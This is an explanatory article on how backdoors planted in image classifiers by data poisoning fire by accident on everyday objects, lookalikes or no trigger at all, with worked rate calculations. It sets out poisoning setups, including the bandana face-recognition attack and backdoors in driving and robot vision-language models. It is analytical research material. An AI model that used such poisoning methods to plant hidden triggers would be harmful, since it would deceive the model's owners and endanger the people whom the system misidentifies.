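# Accidental activation of image backdoors keyed to everyday objects, colours and textures

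## What an image backdoor is and the three ways it can fire by accident

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a person's name or a type of road sign. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the classifier return a label chosen by an attacker (the target class) whenever a particular pattern or object (the trigger) appears in the picture. On pictures without the trigger, the classifier performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so an owner who tests it on such pictures finds nothing wrong.

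Most research on backdoors has used triggers that ordinary photographs never contain, such as a block of odd pixels in one corner. Other attacks use everyday things such as a bandana, a green car or a striped wall. These also appear in pictures taken by people who know nothing of the attack, so the backdoor can fire by accident.

### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, planted backdoors in face-recognition models using objects that people wear. They photographed ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, without a trigger and with each of seven ordinary objects, including a bandana, sunglasses and clip-on earrings. To plant a bandana backdoor, they chose one volunteer as the target class and labelled pictures of volunteers wearing the bandana with the target's name, whoever was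 in them. A training example that an attacker has altered or relabelled is called a poisoned example. They assumed the attacker could add such pictures to the training data but had no other control over training.

In their main comparison one training picture in four was a poisoned example. Their collection held 535 clean photographs, of which they trained on four-fifths, so the mixture comes to roughly 430 honest pictures and 140 poisoned ones. Training then searches for the model parameters, written θ, that make this total as small as possible:

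$$\min_{\theta}\ \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

The *n* clean pictures $x_i$ have their true labels $y_i$, and the *m* poisoned pictures $x'_j$ all have the target label $y_t$. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the picture's label. It is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

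If Ana is one of the volunteers and Ben is the target, the first sum pushes the model to answer "Ana" for Ana, as in ordinary training. This also helps the attacker. A model that answered "Ben" to every face would have a high loss on the clean pictures, so training on them keeps the backdoor from firing when no bandana is in view. The second sum pushes the model to answer "Ben" for anyone in a bandana, including Ana. Ana's face therefore has a different label in each sum. Training can make both sums small only if the model uses something that distinguishes the poisoned pictures from the clean ones, and the bandana is the obvious candidate.

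Neither sum determines which property of the bandana the model uses to separate poisoned pictures from clean ones, and this causes many of the problems attackers face later. Responding to a strip of cloth, a patch of strong colour or a partly covered face might lower the loss as well as responding to the exact object, unless the clean pictures happen to include people in headbands or hats, labelled with their correct names.

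VGG16, one of the three standard networks they tried, classified 98% of the held-out bandana pictures as the target class (the attack success rate), while its accuracy on clean pictures (clean accuracy) stayed at 100%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the field's common measures. Neither measure includes errors on people in headbands unless the clean test pictures include someone wearing one.

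An attacker with more control can tune the balance between the two sums. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) hide the attack in the code that computes the loss and weight each part separately, as $\alpha_0\ell_m+\alpha_1\ell_{m^*}$, where $\ell_m$ is the loss on the main task and $\ell_{m^*}$ the loss on the backdoor task. The two tasks conflict because the correct output for the same bandana picture is "Ana" in one and "Ben" in the other, and if the weights are badly chosen, the model fails to learn one of them. The bandana experiment has no explicit weights, so the share of poisoned examples sets the balance.

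### Digital patterns and everyday features

The clearest case of a trigger that cannot turn up by chance is in *BadNets* (2017), which set the pattern for most later work. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to read handwritten digits, and their trigger was one bright pixel, or a small group of them, in the bottom right corner. They first checked that this corner was dark in every unaltered picture, and wrote that this ensured "that there would be no false positives". With the single pixel, the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of pictures with the trigger. Their error on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a user who tested only on clean pictures would accept them.

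In the same paper, Gu and colleagues digitally pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto pictures of road signs and trained a detector to classify stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. An attacker can therefore trigger the backdoor without altering the digital image, which makes the attack far more practical, but anyone else who sticks a yellow note on a stop sign can trigger it too.

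A natural-feature trigger is one that occurs in ordinary scenes, and it can be an object, a colour or a texture. The bandana is an object trigger, as is the mug in *DETOUR* (2026), an attack on object detectors (models that locate and name things in a picture). Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues used a colour trigger in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), training models to label green cars as birds. They also used a texture trigger, a wall with vertical stripes behind the car. Abbasi and colleagues classify these as "semantic triggers" and name clothing colour, accessories and background objects as typical.

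Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define $X$ as the pictures that belong to the model's normal task and $X^*$ as the pictures that set off the backdoor. The two sets don't overlap when the trigger is a pixel pattern, but when the trigger is semantic, some pictures in $X$ already contain it without an attacker changing them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that $X^*$ must then be a small part of $X$, because a backdoored model will get its main task wrong on every picture in the overlap.

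They group physical objects with pixel patterns, reasoning that the attacker adds the object to the scene. For a bandana, this holds only if nobody else wears one. Wenger and colleagues instead concluded from their photographs that physical objects are stealthier than digital patterns but "less unique", and that false positives are a weakness specific to physical objects.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a feature that was already in the dataset, and that an attacker can use a rare existing feature as the trigger. It also cites a finding about models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Adding antlers to pictures of other things makes these models more likely to answer "deer", though no attacker planted that rule. *Detecting Semantic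 Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) also describes natural inputs that act as "unintended" semantic backdoors. An odd answer on an innocent picture therefore doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because models without one also learn shortcuts. The accidents described below all involve planted backdoors.

### Coincidental, lookalike and trigger-free activation

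Papers on backdoors tend to call any unwanted firing a false positive. That term can mean at least three different things, and the names used for them here do not come from the literature.

Coincidental activation happens when the real trigger appears in an innocent picture. If a visitor walks past the camera in the same kind of bandana that the attacker used, the system logs her as Ben, as the poisoned examples trained it to do. Other things being equal, an attacker who makes the trigger more robust makes this kind of accident more likely. *DETOUR* trains on its mug from many viewing angles and at many sizes and positions so that the backdoor fires for cameras at varying distances, and the same training would make it more likely to fire on a stranger's matching mug.

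Lookalike activation happens when something that resembles the trigger sets off the backdoor. Headbands and hats did this to the bandana models of Wenger and colleagues often enough that they proposed a remedy. It happens because, as described above, the training objective doesn't penalise a rule broader than the attacker wanted. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that backdoor training sends many distinct pixel patterns to one shared region of the model's internal representation. They found their alternative triggers by deliberate optimisation, so it is unclear how often everyday pictures land in that region.

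In trigger-free activation, the backdoor fires when neither the trigger nor a lookalike is in view. The best example is the earring trigger in the same face experiments. The network relied on features in the middle of the face, and the earrings hung at its edge, so the model had trouble using them to tell poisoned pictures from clean ones. Clean accuracy fell to 92% on VGG16 and to 63% on DenseNet. Wenger and colleagues suggest that the models instead linked the target's name to facial features of the people in the poisoned pictures, and so gave the same name to people without earrings who had those features in clean test pictures. The misclassified clean faces did tend to be assigned to the target class, but they present this as support for a hypothesis and did not test the mechanism separately.

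Using a trigger that never occurs in nature does not prevent this last kind of accident. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained a model with an artificial pixel pattern as the trigger and "bird" as the target class. They needed 20,000 benign images because with fewer the model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds, even without the pattern. The attack loss had outweighed the clean loss, so the model had learned something close to "answer bird" instead of "if the pattern is present, answer bird".

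Which of the three kinds an accident belongs to depends partly on what the attacker meant the trigger to be. A red bandana on a stranger is a coincidence if the attacker meant any bandana to work, and a lookalike if the attacker meant only one particular blue bandana. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, defined the trigger narrowly. In their illustration, a face-recognition system identifies anyone wearing one pair of reading glasses as the target, while a different pair is supposed to have no effect. Labelling Ben's own bareheaded face "Ben" is correct and doesn't count as an accident.

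### Whether a firing is an accident depends on the attacker's aim

Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many participants each train a copy of a model on their own private data and a server averages the results. They showed that a single malicious participant can insert a backdoor into the shared model. They focused on semantic backdoors, which produce the attacker's chosen output on unmodified digital images. In their motivating example, an attacker wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. He has no access to the cars' cameras, so without a backdoor he would have to alter hundreds of physical billboards in public. With one, every car running the model misreads the advertisement wherever it appears. The attacker wants the backdoor to fire on ordinary billboards, which would count as coincidental activation in other attacks.

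More recent work has extended the idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or write captions for them. In one of the attacks in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), the model inserts a fixed phrase into its output whenever a chosen concept appears in a natural image, without anyone adding a trigger to the picture. For example, it might answer "banana" to an unrelated question.

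Chen and colleagues consider a very different attacker, who wants to enter a building by making its face recognition system mistake him for an employee with access to most of the rooms. They compare the trigger to a password, a "backdoor key" that should stay secret so that nobody else can use it. Every accidental activation works against this attacker. An employee who happens to own the same glasses could be logged in under somebody else's name, which would expose the secret. Wenger and colleagues add that false positives could make the model's owner suspicious, perhaps as early as training or validation.

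The 2018 paper leaves the choice between these aims to the attacker. He can pick a feature that occurs naturally, such as a car colour, so that the backdoor fires without any action from him, or something that only he has, such as "a special hat or glasses", so that he controls when it fires. A bandana from an ordinary shop falls between the two. An attacker could wear it past a camera without attracting attention, but other people wear bandanas too and could set off the backdoor by accident.

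Even an attacker who is happy for strangers to trigger his backdoor is limited in which common sights he can use. Berta and colleagues point out that the best trigger inputs overlap little or not at all with the model's normal task, because a larger overlap would lower its performance on ordinary data. They suggest landmarks, vegetation or styles of clothing. Green cars fit this advice poorly because, although few cars are green, anyone testing a classifier meant to recognise cars may well show it one.

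## How accidental activation is measured and how often it would occur

Every published rate of accidental activation is the number of pictures that set off the backdoor divided by the number of pictures tested. The choice of test pictures determines which accidents the rate can include. If researchers test only pictures without a bandana, for example, the rate can't include activations caused by strangers who happen to wear one. Researchers have chosen different kinds of test pictures from one paper to the next, and some have given different rates almost the same name.

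### Counting errors on clean pictures

An accidental firing lowers clean accuracy, the share of clean test pictures labelled correctly, but so does any ordinary mistake.

Chen and colleagues tested their face-recognition models on 12,830 pictures, ten of each of 1,283 people. A model trained only on unpoisoned data scored 97.83%, and models with a backdoor keyed to glasses scored between 97.50% and 98.00%. If such a backdoor activated by accident on one clean picture in a thousand, it would cause about 13 wrong answers and lower clean accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the 0.5-point spread among the backdoored models.

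The same pictures would give a sharper measure if researchers counted only those the model misclassifies as the target class. The model without the backdoor made about 278 mistakes. If these were spread evenly over all the wrong names, there would be about 0.2 per name, so 13 extra mistakes on a single name would stand out. Real mistakes probably cluster on people who look alike, which would make the extra ones harder to spot. Wenger and colleagues mapped their earring models' mistakes in this way.

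Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, planted backdoors in vision-language models that look at a road scene and recommend what the car should do. The triggers were everyday objects such as a traffic cone or a balloon, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend sudden braking or sudden acceleration. The study's false attack rate is the share of benign test images on which the model recommends the attacker's action, so it doesn't count other mistakes. The benign images were 1,000 held-out, unedited front-camera frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings.

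"Benign" here means that nobody added a trigger to the frame, but a real cone may still be in view. The nuScenes test images do include real cones, since Ni and colleagues took five pictures of them for a separate experiment. If any of the 1,000 frames show cones, the rate for the cone trigger mixes coincidental firing with the other two kinds, and it could exceed the rate for balloons just because roads have more cones than balloons.

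The false attack rate may also overstate accidental activation in the braking version, because sudden braking is sometimes good advice. A model without a backdoor might recommend it on a few of the 1,000 frames, and the rate would count those answers as accidental activations. The comparison of these rates doesn't include a model without a backdoor, so readers can't subtract those answers. Sudden acceleration is much less likely to be good advice.

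*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that call software tools for a user, reports a similar total for text. It measures how many of 5,000 general-purpose queries set off a backdoor keyed to particular words. With a one-word trigger, the rate was between 0.8% and 1.2%, depending on the model. It fell to 0.3% or less with two words and to 0.1% with five. If the collection is unfiltered, a total like this weights each kind of accidental activation by how often its cause appears there, so it applies only where people submit similar inputs.

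### Counting firings on lookalikes

Other researchers test objects that might be mistaken for the trigger. Chen and colleagues call their measure the "attack success rate with a wrong key". It is the share of pictures carrying a wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses, that the model labels as the target. The measure excludes pictures whose true label is the target, so that correct answers aren't counted.

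They also made this count stricter than their others by removing the confidence threshold. Elsewhere in the paper, a prediction counts only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85, and anything less is "not sure". For wrong keys, the target label counts even if its probability is only slightly higher than any other label's. They wrote that an effective attack should score 0% on this measure, and theirs did.

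The definition doesn't specify how similar a wrong key must be to the real one. In one attack, the key was a single photograph of a face, and the wrong key was another photograph with faint random noise added. That is almost an ordinary clean picture, so the test measures something close to trigger-free activation. When the key was a pair of glasses, the wrong keys were other sunglasses and reading glasses, which does test lookalikes. Both tests are reported under the same name, with a result of 0%.

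Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers wearing 26 common accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. They report a false positive rate for each accessory, which is the share of its photographs that set off the backdoor. Their description doesn't make clear whether the target's own photographs count. They seem to have left them out, because 14 of 15 extra pairs of sunglasses had a rate of zero. If correct answers on the target had counted, every pair the target wore would have scored above zero.

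Their attack success rate, however, seems to include the target's own pictures. The comparison models without a backdoor score about 10% on it, as would a model that identified everyone correctly when one volunteer in ten is the target. If all ten volunteers contributed equally, excluding the target's pictures would lower the bandana's success rate only from 98% to about 97.8%, and that of the weak earring trigger from 69% to about 66%.

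The meaning of a low false positive rate also depends on the number of possible labels. If a wide hat confuses a model so badly that it guesses at random, a model with ten names will pick the target about one time in ten, even without a backdoor, while one with 1,283 names will do so less than one time in a thousand. A false positive rate of 8% could therefore be plain confusion in the ten-person models of Wenger and colleagues, but in the models of Chen and colleagues it would almost certainly come from the backdoor. Running the same photographs through a model without a backdoor would distinguish these causes. Confusion can't explain rates above one half, such as the rate for headbands in the bandana models.

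An average over objects can also mislead, because it gives every object the same weight. If headbands set off a backdoor 80% of the time and face masks never do, the average is 40%. But if ten people wear masks for every one who wears a headband, only about 7% of the people wearing either one would set it off.

The same paper uses "false positive rate" differently when discussing defences, to mean the share of innocent pictures that a detector flags as suspicious. Wenger and colleagues set one detector, STRIP, to a rate of 5%, which measures the detector's mistakes regardless of what the backdoor does.

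In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) proposed the "false triggered rate" for text backdoors keyed to whole sentences. Ordinary users hardly ever type the complete sentence, but they do type parts of it, such as "I have watched this movie last weekend", and these parts often set off the backdoor. The false triggered rate is the share of texts containing only part of the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. In their code repository, lancopku's *SOS*, they describe an attack designed to fire if and only if all the trigger words are present. The nearest equivalent for images would be a test on a strip of the bandana's cloth, or on a bandana half covered by hair.

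### Counting whole episodes

A very similar name has a different meaning in robotics. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in vision-language models that control simulated household robots. The model chooses each action from the current camera frame. When a knife comes into view (or a vase, in the second of the two simulators), the model is meant to abandon the user's task and carry out the attacker's plan.

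Their "false triggering rate" is the share of trigger-free test scenarios in which the robot writes out the backdoor's reasoning, for instance that it sees a knife when there is none. They describe 100 such scenarios for each simulator, but some of their rates, such as 81.3%, can't be a count out of 100, so at least some must use a different denominator. Because no scenario contains the trigger, the rate excludes coincidental activation. It includes lookalikes only where the simulated rooms happen to contain them. It also wouldn't count a robot that began the attacker's plan without writing the matching reasoning.

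The unit is a whole run, and a run contains many pictures. If each frame has a chance *b* of setting off the backdoor, and frames behave independently, a run of *T* frames has a false trigger with probability

$$1-(1-b)^{T}.$$

Runs in the benign training data for the knife simulator average about 23 steps. If test runs are of similar length, a rate of 0.1% per frame is equivalent to about 2% per run, and a rate of 10% per run to about 0.5% per frame. A per-run false triggering rate for robots is therefore not comparable with a false attack rate for single driving frames, though both are percentages of benign tests.

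Zhan and colleagues also report a triggering F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the robot's switches to the attacker's plan that it makes correctly. Recall is the share of trigger appearances at which it switches as the attacker intended. The correct moment is the first frame that shows the trigger. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

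Precision depends on how common the trigger is among the pictures tested, and triggers are far more common in tests than in ordinary life. Suppose a classifier fires on 98% of pictures with the trigger and 2% of pictures without it. On a test with 100 pictures of each kind, it fires correctly 98 times and wrongly twice, so F1 is 0.98. On 100,000 pictures, of which 100 contain the trigger, it still fires correctly 98 times but wrongly 1,998 times. Precision drops to about 5% and F1 to 0.09.

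The table below sets out which accidents each measure can include.

| Measure | Bottom of the fraction | Coincidental | Lookalike | Trigger-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Clean test pictures | Only if some contain the trigger | Only if some contain a lookalike | Yes, mixed with ordinary mistakes |
| Wrong-key success rate, Chen and colleagues | Pictures with a wrong key, except the target's own | No | Yes | Not separately |
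| False positive rate per object, Wenger and colleagues | Photographs of one accessory | No | Yes | Not separately |
| False triggered rate, Yang and colleagues | Texts with part of the trigger | No | Yes | Not separately |
| False attack rate, Ni and colleagues | Unedited driving frames | Only if some contain the trigger | Only if some contain a lookalike | Yes |
| False triggering rate, Zhan and colleagues | Trigger-free robot runs | No | Only if the rooms contain a lookalike | Yes |
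| Triggering F1, Zhan and colleagues | Combines switches to the attacker's plan and trigger appearances | No | Only if the rooms contain a lookalike | Yes, mixed with missed triggers |

Most rows have no figure for coincidental activation. Researchers measure how often a backdoor fires on its real trigger, but they call this the attack success rate and treat it as a measure of the attacker's success. That rate also estimates how often the backdoor would fire on a stranger who happens to wear the trigger.

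### From rates to an expected number of firings

The number that matters in use is how many innocent pictures set off the backdoor each day. None of these measures gives it, because it depends on how often the trigger and its lookalikes appear as well as on how the model responds to them.

Every innocent picture belongs to one of three groups. It contains the trigger, or it contains a lookalike but no trigger, or it contains neither. (If a picture shows two lookalikes, it goes with whichever sets off the backdoor more often.) The overall false-trigger rate *F* is the sum of the groups' shares, each multiplied by its own firing rate:

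$$F = p\,s+\sum_k q_k r_k+\Bigl(1-p-\sum_k q_k\Bigr)b$$

Here *p* is the prevalence of the trigger and *s* is the attack success rate. The prevalence of lookalike *k* is $q_k$, and $r_k$ is the rate at which it sets off the backdoor. The last term multiplies the share of pictures that remain by *b*, the trigger-free rate. Out of *N* innocent pictures, the expected number of firings is *N* times *F*. Clustered firings, such as those caused by an employee who wears a headband every Friday, make some days much worse than others but don't change this average.

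Tests of individual objects, like those of Wenger and colleagues, give $r_k$. A test on pictures with neither the trigger nor a lookalike gives *b*. The attack success rate gives *s*, though only approximately, since researchers usually measure it on people who posed for the test. Chen and colleagues tested the backdoor on a person absent from the training photographs by training on four friends in real sunglasses and testing on a fifth. For two of the five friends, the backdoor fired on every photograph after 40 poisoned examples, while for the others it stayed below 100% even after 200. Wenger and colleagues filmed their own volunteers in a bandana in a new setting with a different phone, and the backdoor fired on 95% of the frames. A stranger in the attacker's bandana would probably set it off somewhat less often than the headline rate of 98%.

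The prevalences *p* and $q_k$ depend on where the camera is. Headbands are common in gyms and rare in banks, so the same model can have very different false-trigger rates in the two places.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a camera system processes 100,000 innocent pictures a day. The trigger appears in 0.1% of them and activates the backdoor in 98% of those. Lookalikes together appear in 2% and activate it in half of those. The backdoor also activates on 0.1% of the remaining pictures. None of these figures comes from a real system.

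| Group | Pictures a day | Firing rate | Expected firings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in view | 100 | 98% | 98 |
| Lookalike in view | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Neither | 97,900 | 0.1% | 98 |
| All innocent pictures | 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,196 |

Lookalikes cause more than four-fifths of the accidents because there are twenty times as many of them as real triggers, although the backdoor responds to them only about half as readily. In this example, they cause more firings than coincidences whenever the backdoor fires on more than 4.9% of lookalikes (98 divided by 2,000).

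If the attacker trains the model more carefully and brings the lookalike rate down to 5%, lookalikes cause 100 firings a day and the total falls to about 296. Further work on lookalikes would then help little, because the three groups contribute almost equally and even a lookalike rate of zero would leave 196 firings a day.

Even a small trigger-free rate matters because it applies to nearly every picture. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, trigger-free pictures alone would produce 979 firings, about as many as the lookalikes did in the original example.

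Suppose next that the attacker walks past the camera ten times a day with the trigger in view, adding ten pictures to the 100,000. The backdoor fires on an average of 9.8 of those ten. These firings make up 0.8% of the day's total in the original example and 3.2% after the improvement in the lookalike rate. This share is the precision that would go into the F1 score if someone measured it where the system runs.

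Better training alone can't make most of the firings the attacker's own. Even if the model fired only on the real trigger, strangers carrying it would set the model off 98 times a day, against 9.8 for the attacker, so about nine firings in ten would be accidents. For half the firings to be his, he would need both perfect specificity and a trigger that occurs in about one innocent picture in 10,000. He could also present the trigger more often, but that would make him more likely to be seen with it.

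If the attacker wants strangers' sightings to set off the backdoor, as in the billboard example, the 98 coincidental firings count as successes. Even then, only about 9% of all firings in the original example would be ones he wanted, because most would still come from lookalikes.

An attacker can make a trigger rarer by requiring two objects at once, a design that Zhan and colleagues mention but did not test. If bandanas are in view in 0.1% of pictures and sunglasses in 5%, and the two are unrelated, both appear in only 5 pictures out of 100,000. The true figure is probably higher, since people wear both outdoors. Each object on its own then becomes a lookalike, a problem that Yang and colleagues found with parts of sentences. Sunglasses without a bandana would appear in nearly 5,000 pictures a day. If they set off the backdoor only 2% of the time, they would cause about 100 firings, and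 the attacker would have gained nothing over the 98 coincidences he started with.

### What a small test would find

The published tests would give very different results for this invented model, which has a false-trigger rate of 1.2%. Measuring the false attack rate on 1,000 unfiltered frames would find about 12 firings, ten of them from lookalikes. This would be a poor measure of coincidences, because a sample that size contains one picture with the trigger on average, and 37% of such samples contain none.

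If researchers removed every trigger and lookalike and tested 100 of the remaining pictures, the backdoor would activate 0.1 times on average. The measured rate would be 0% in about nine out of ten such tests.

A result of zero sets an upper limit on the true rate, which shrinks as the test grows. If the true rate is *b* and the *n* pictures are independent, the chance of seeing no firings is $(1-b)^n$, which falls to 5% when *b* is about 3/*n*. Zero firings in 100 pictures is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%. In the example, a trigger-free rate of 3% would mean over 2,900 accidental activations a day.

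Zhan and colleagues report a false triggering rate of 0% for their finished method in the robot experiments. In the knife simulator, the 100 trigger-free scenarios come from 18 scenes and 39 tasks, so many of them share a room or a task. They provide less evidence than 100 unrelated trials would, and the true rate per run could be somewhat above 3% and still plausibly produce no false activations.

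Finally, the number of firings can exceed the number of people affected, because a camera may photograph each passer-by many times. A visitor in a headband who appears in ten frames could trigger the backdoor in any of them. If the frames were independent and each fired half the time, the system would almost certainly misname her at least once. Successive frames look alike, so the real chance lies somewhere between one half and near certainty. A system that accepts only confident answers, like the one with the 0.85 threshold, would misname her less often. The 1,196 firings a day could come from a thousand visitors or from a few dozen employees who often wear hats.

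## Tests with real objects that resemble the trigger

In the camera example, the total number of accidents depended most on how often lookalikes set off the backdoor. Only tests with real objects can measure that rate. Wenger and colleagues ran such tests for two triggers, a bandana and a pair of sunglasses. For the sunglasses, either almost none or all of the other pairs set off the backdoor, depending on whether the training data included three people wearing eyeglasses.

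### Headbands, hats and the bandana backdoor

Wenger and colleagues chose these two triggers because they work reliably and resemble things many people wear, such as hats, scarves and eyeglasses. They tested the 26 accessories on ten models for each trigger, each model with a different volunteer as the target.

With the bandana as the trigger, more than half of the 26 accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. Hats did so at very high rates, as did headbands in several colours. The models therefore probably didn't rely on the bandana's colour alone, since headbands of most other colours would then not have set off the backdoor.

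With sunglasses as the trigger, the 26 accessories set off the backdoor 20% of the time on average. The bandana result isn't directly comparable because it counts the accessories above a threshold. But if at least 14 accessories had rates above 50%, the bandana average must have been at least about 27%, even if the other 12 never set off the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues call the 20% low, but it is still twice the rate expected from a model guessing at random among ten names.

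As far as the description shows, all the models had already learned to recognise the people in these photographs. A familiar face gives the model evidence for the right name, which the accessory has to outweigh. Without that evidence, the backdoor might fire on strangers in headbands more often than these rates suggest. The researchers didn't test lookalikes for their other triggers, although some have obvious ones. For example, white tape on the face looks much like a sticking plaster.

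### Three people in eyeglasses

Wenger and colleagues also tested the sunglasses backdoor with 15 other pairs of sunglasses, and only one pair ever activated it. Even if that pair activated it every time, the average activation rate for the 15 would be under 7%, about a third of the average for the 26 mixed accessories. The models therefore responded less to the other sunglasses than to the mixed accessories, most of which look less like the trigger to a person.

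They traced this to three of the ten volunteers, who wore eyeglasses in the clean training photographs. When they trained new models on only the other seven, all 15 pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time, and the average rate for the 26 accessories rose above 50%.

Nobody included the eyeglasses to narrow the backdoor. If the three volunteers wore them in all their clean photographs, they supplied about 130 correctly labelled pictures of eyewear, against roughly 140 poisoned examples. An attacker who can add pictures to a training set but can't see the rest of it therefore can't tell how broad the backdoor will be. He can add correctly labelled pictures of similar objects himself, as Wenger and colleagues did for the bandana, using photographs of volunteers in other bandanas labelled with their own names.

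Removing three people also cut the number of names from ten to seven and the clean photographs by about 30%, which weakens the comparison. A better control would have removed three people without eyeglasses, but the appendix doesn't report one. The smaller number of names can't explain much, because random guessing among seven names would pick the target only 14% of the time. The loss of data is harder to rule out, because the 26 accessories include masks, scarves and jewellery, and it isn't obvious why pictures of eyeglasses would have kept the backdoor from firing on those. Perhaps the models learned from the eyeglass wearers that an object on the face is weak evidence for the target, or the models trained on fewer people learned cruder rules.

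The ten-person models might also have made mistakes on the other sunglasses that the false positive rate doesn't count. People in sunglasses look somewhat like people in eyeglasses, so a model might have identified them as one of the three eyeglass wearers instead of the target. But in three of the ten models the target was an eyeglass wearer, so the same mistake would have counted as a false positive. If the false positive rate is zero for all ten models, this explanation fails, and the models must have distinguished the trigger from nearly all the other sunglasses. Which feature they used is unknown. Dark lenses would distinguish the trigger from eyeglasses, but presumably not from most of the 15 test pairs.

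### Why a backdoor spreads beyond its trigger

Because the training objective doesn't fix which property of the trigger the model uses, a broad rule can lower the loss as much as a narrow one. A simplified calculation shows how this lets headbands activate a bandana backdoor. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only candidates, and let *M* be the model's score for Ben minus its score for Ana, so that the model answers "Ben" when *M* is above zero. If training brings *M* to −5 on Ana's bare face and to +5 on Ana in the bandana, the bandana must add 10. A headband that adds more than 5 would then also make the model answer "Ben".

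Wenger and colleagues started from networks that had already learned to recognise faces and retrained only the last two layers, so most of the features the models could use already existed. If we treat those last layers as a single weighted sum, the bandana changes the features by some amount $d_b$ and changes *M* by $u\cdot d_b$, where *u* is Ben's weights minus Ana's. When the training data contain only bare faces and bandanas, a simple way to get the required 10 is for *u* to point in the same direction as $d_b$. A headband changes the features by a different amount, $d_h$, and so adds

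$$u\cdot d_h = 10\times\frac{d_h\cdot d_b}{d_b\cdot d_b}.$$

The fraction is the share of the bandana's effect on the features that the headband reproduces. If it is 60%, *M* rises from −5 to +1 and the model answers "Ben". If it is 40%, *M* rises only to −1 and the model answers "Ana". A headband can therefore differ from the bandana in many ways and still set off the backdoor, as long as it reproduces more than half of the bandana's effect.

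If the clean data also include a volunteer wearing a headband and labelled with her own name, training has to keep the headband's contribution small by turning *u* towards something the bandana has and the headband lacks, such as a knot or a printed pattern. The eyeglass wearers would have had this effect on the sunglasses backdoor. Real networks aren't linear and the numbers are invented, but the argument doesn't depend on network size. A larger network would have more features that distinguish a bandana from a headband, but the same training data wouldn't push it any harder to use them.

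Some measurements inside the models fit this account. Wenger and colleagues compared the activity of individual units on clean pictures and on pictures with a trigger. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the correlation was 0.67 for the bandana, 0.60 for sunglasses and above 0.8 for the other triggers. They suggest that the network may already represent these objects in clean pictures, unlike a block of odd pixels. If so, the bandana backdoor uses features that the network also uses for other things people wear.

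The same breadth helps the attacker. In another experiment, models were trained only on photographs with digitally pasted sunglasses or a bandana, then tested on people wearing the real objects. The real objects set off the backdoor about as often as the pasted ones. A pasted bandana doesn't follow the folds of the cloth or the light in the room, so the models must have tolerated these differences.

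The bandana and sunglasses backdoors also kept firing at a high rate when the test pictures were blurred, compressed or made noisy, even when the damage visibly lowered clean accuracy. Heavy blur removes the stitching and print that distinguish one bandana from another, so these backdoors don't seem to depend on such details. An attacker would have trouble making a backdoor that depends on those details and also works on poor cameras.

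### Earrings and other triggers away from the face

The calculation also fits the earring models, which classified some faces without earrings as the target class. An earring barely changes the features, so the model would need very large weights to produce 10 from that change. Training can lower the attack loss more easily by raising Ben's score on the faces themselves.

If this explanation is right, the position of the trigger should matter more than the object. Wenger and colleagues tested this by digitally moving the earrings to the middle of the face and the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck, then retraining the models. Clean accuracy changed as follows.

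| Trigger and position | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings on the face | 100% | 85% | 93% |
| Earrings off the face | 91% | 88% | 63% |
| Bandana on the face | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Bandana off the face | 93% | 66% | 64% |
| Sunglasses on the face | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Sunglasses off the face | 90% | 78% | 82% |

Moving a trigger off the face lowered clean accuracy in every case except the earrings on ResNet50. A bandana at the neck harmed DenseNet about as much as the earrings did, so nothing specific to earrings causes the errors.

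These figures also limit how high the trigger-free rate could be. In the DenseNet models with the bandana at the neck, 36% of clean test pictures received a wrong name. If one-tenth of the test pictures showed the target and the model named all of those correctly, at most 40% of bare-faced pictures of other people could have been misidentified as the target. For earrings on VGG16, the same calculation gives at most 10%. The true rates are lower if some errors went to other names, and the researchers' plot of mistakes shows only a tendency towards the target. Even a rate of 1% for VGG16, a tenth of its maximum, would match the higher trigger-free rate in the camera example.

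The damage also grows with the amount of poisoning. When earring pictures made up 40% of the training data for VGG16, the backdoor fired on only 80% of pictures with earrings, and clean accuracy fell to 75%. Adding more poisoned examples to strengthen a weak trigger therefore mostly causes more mistakes on ordinary faces.

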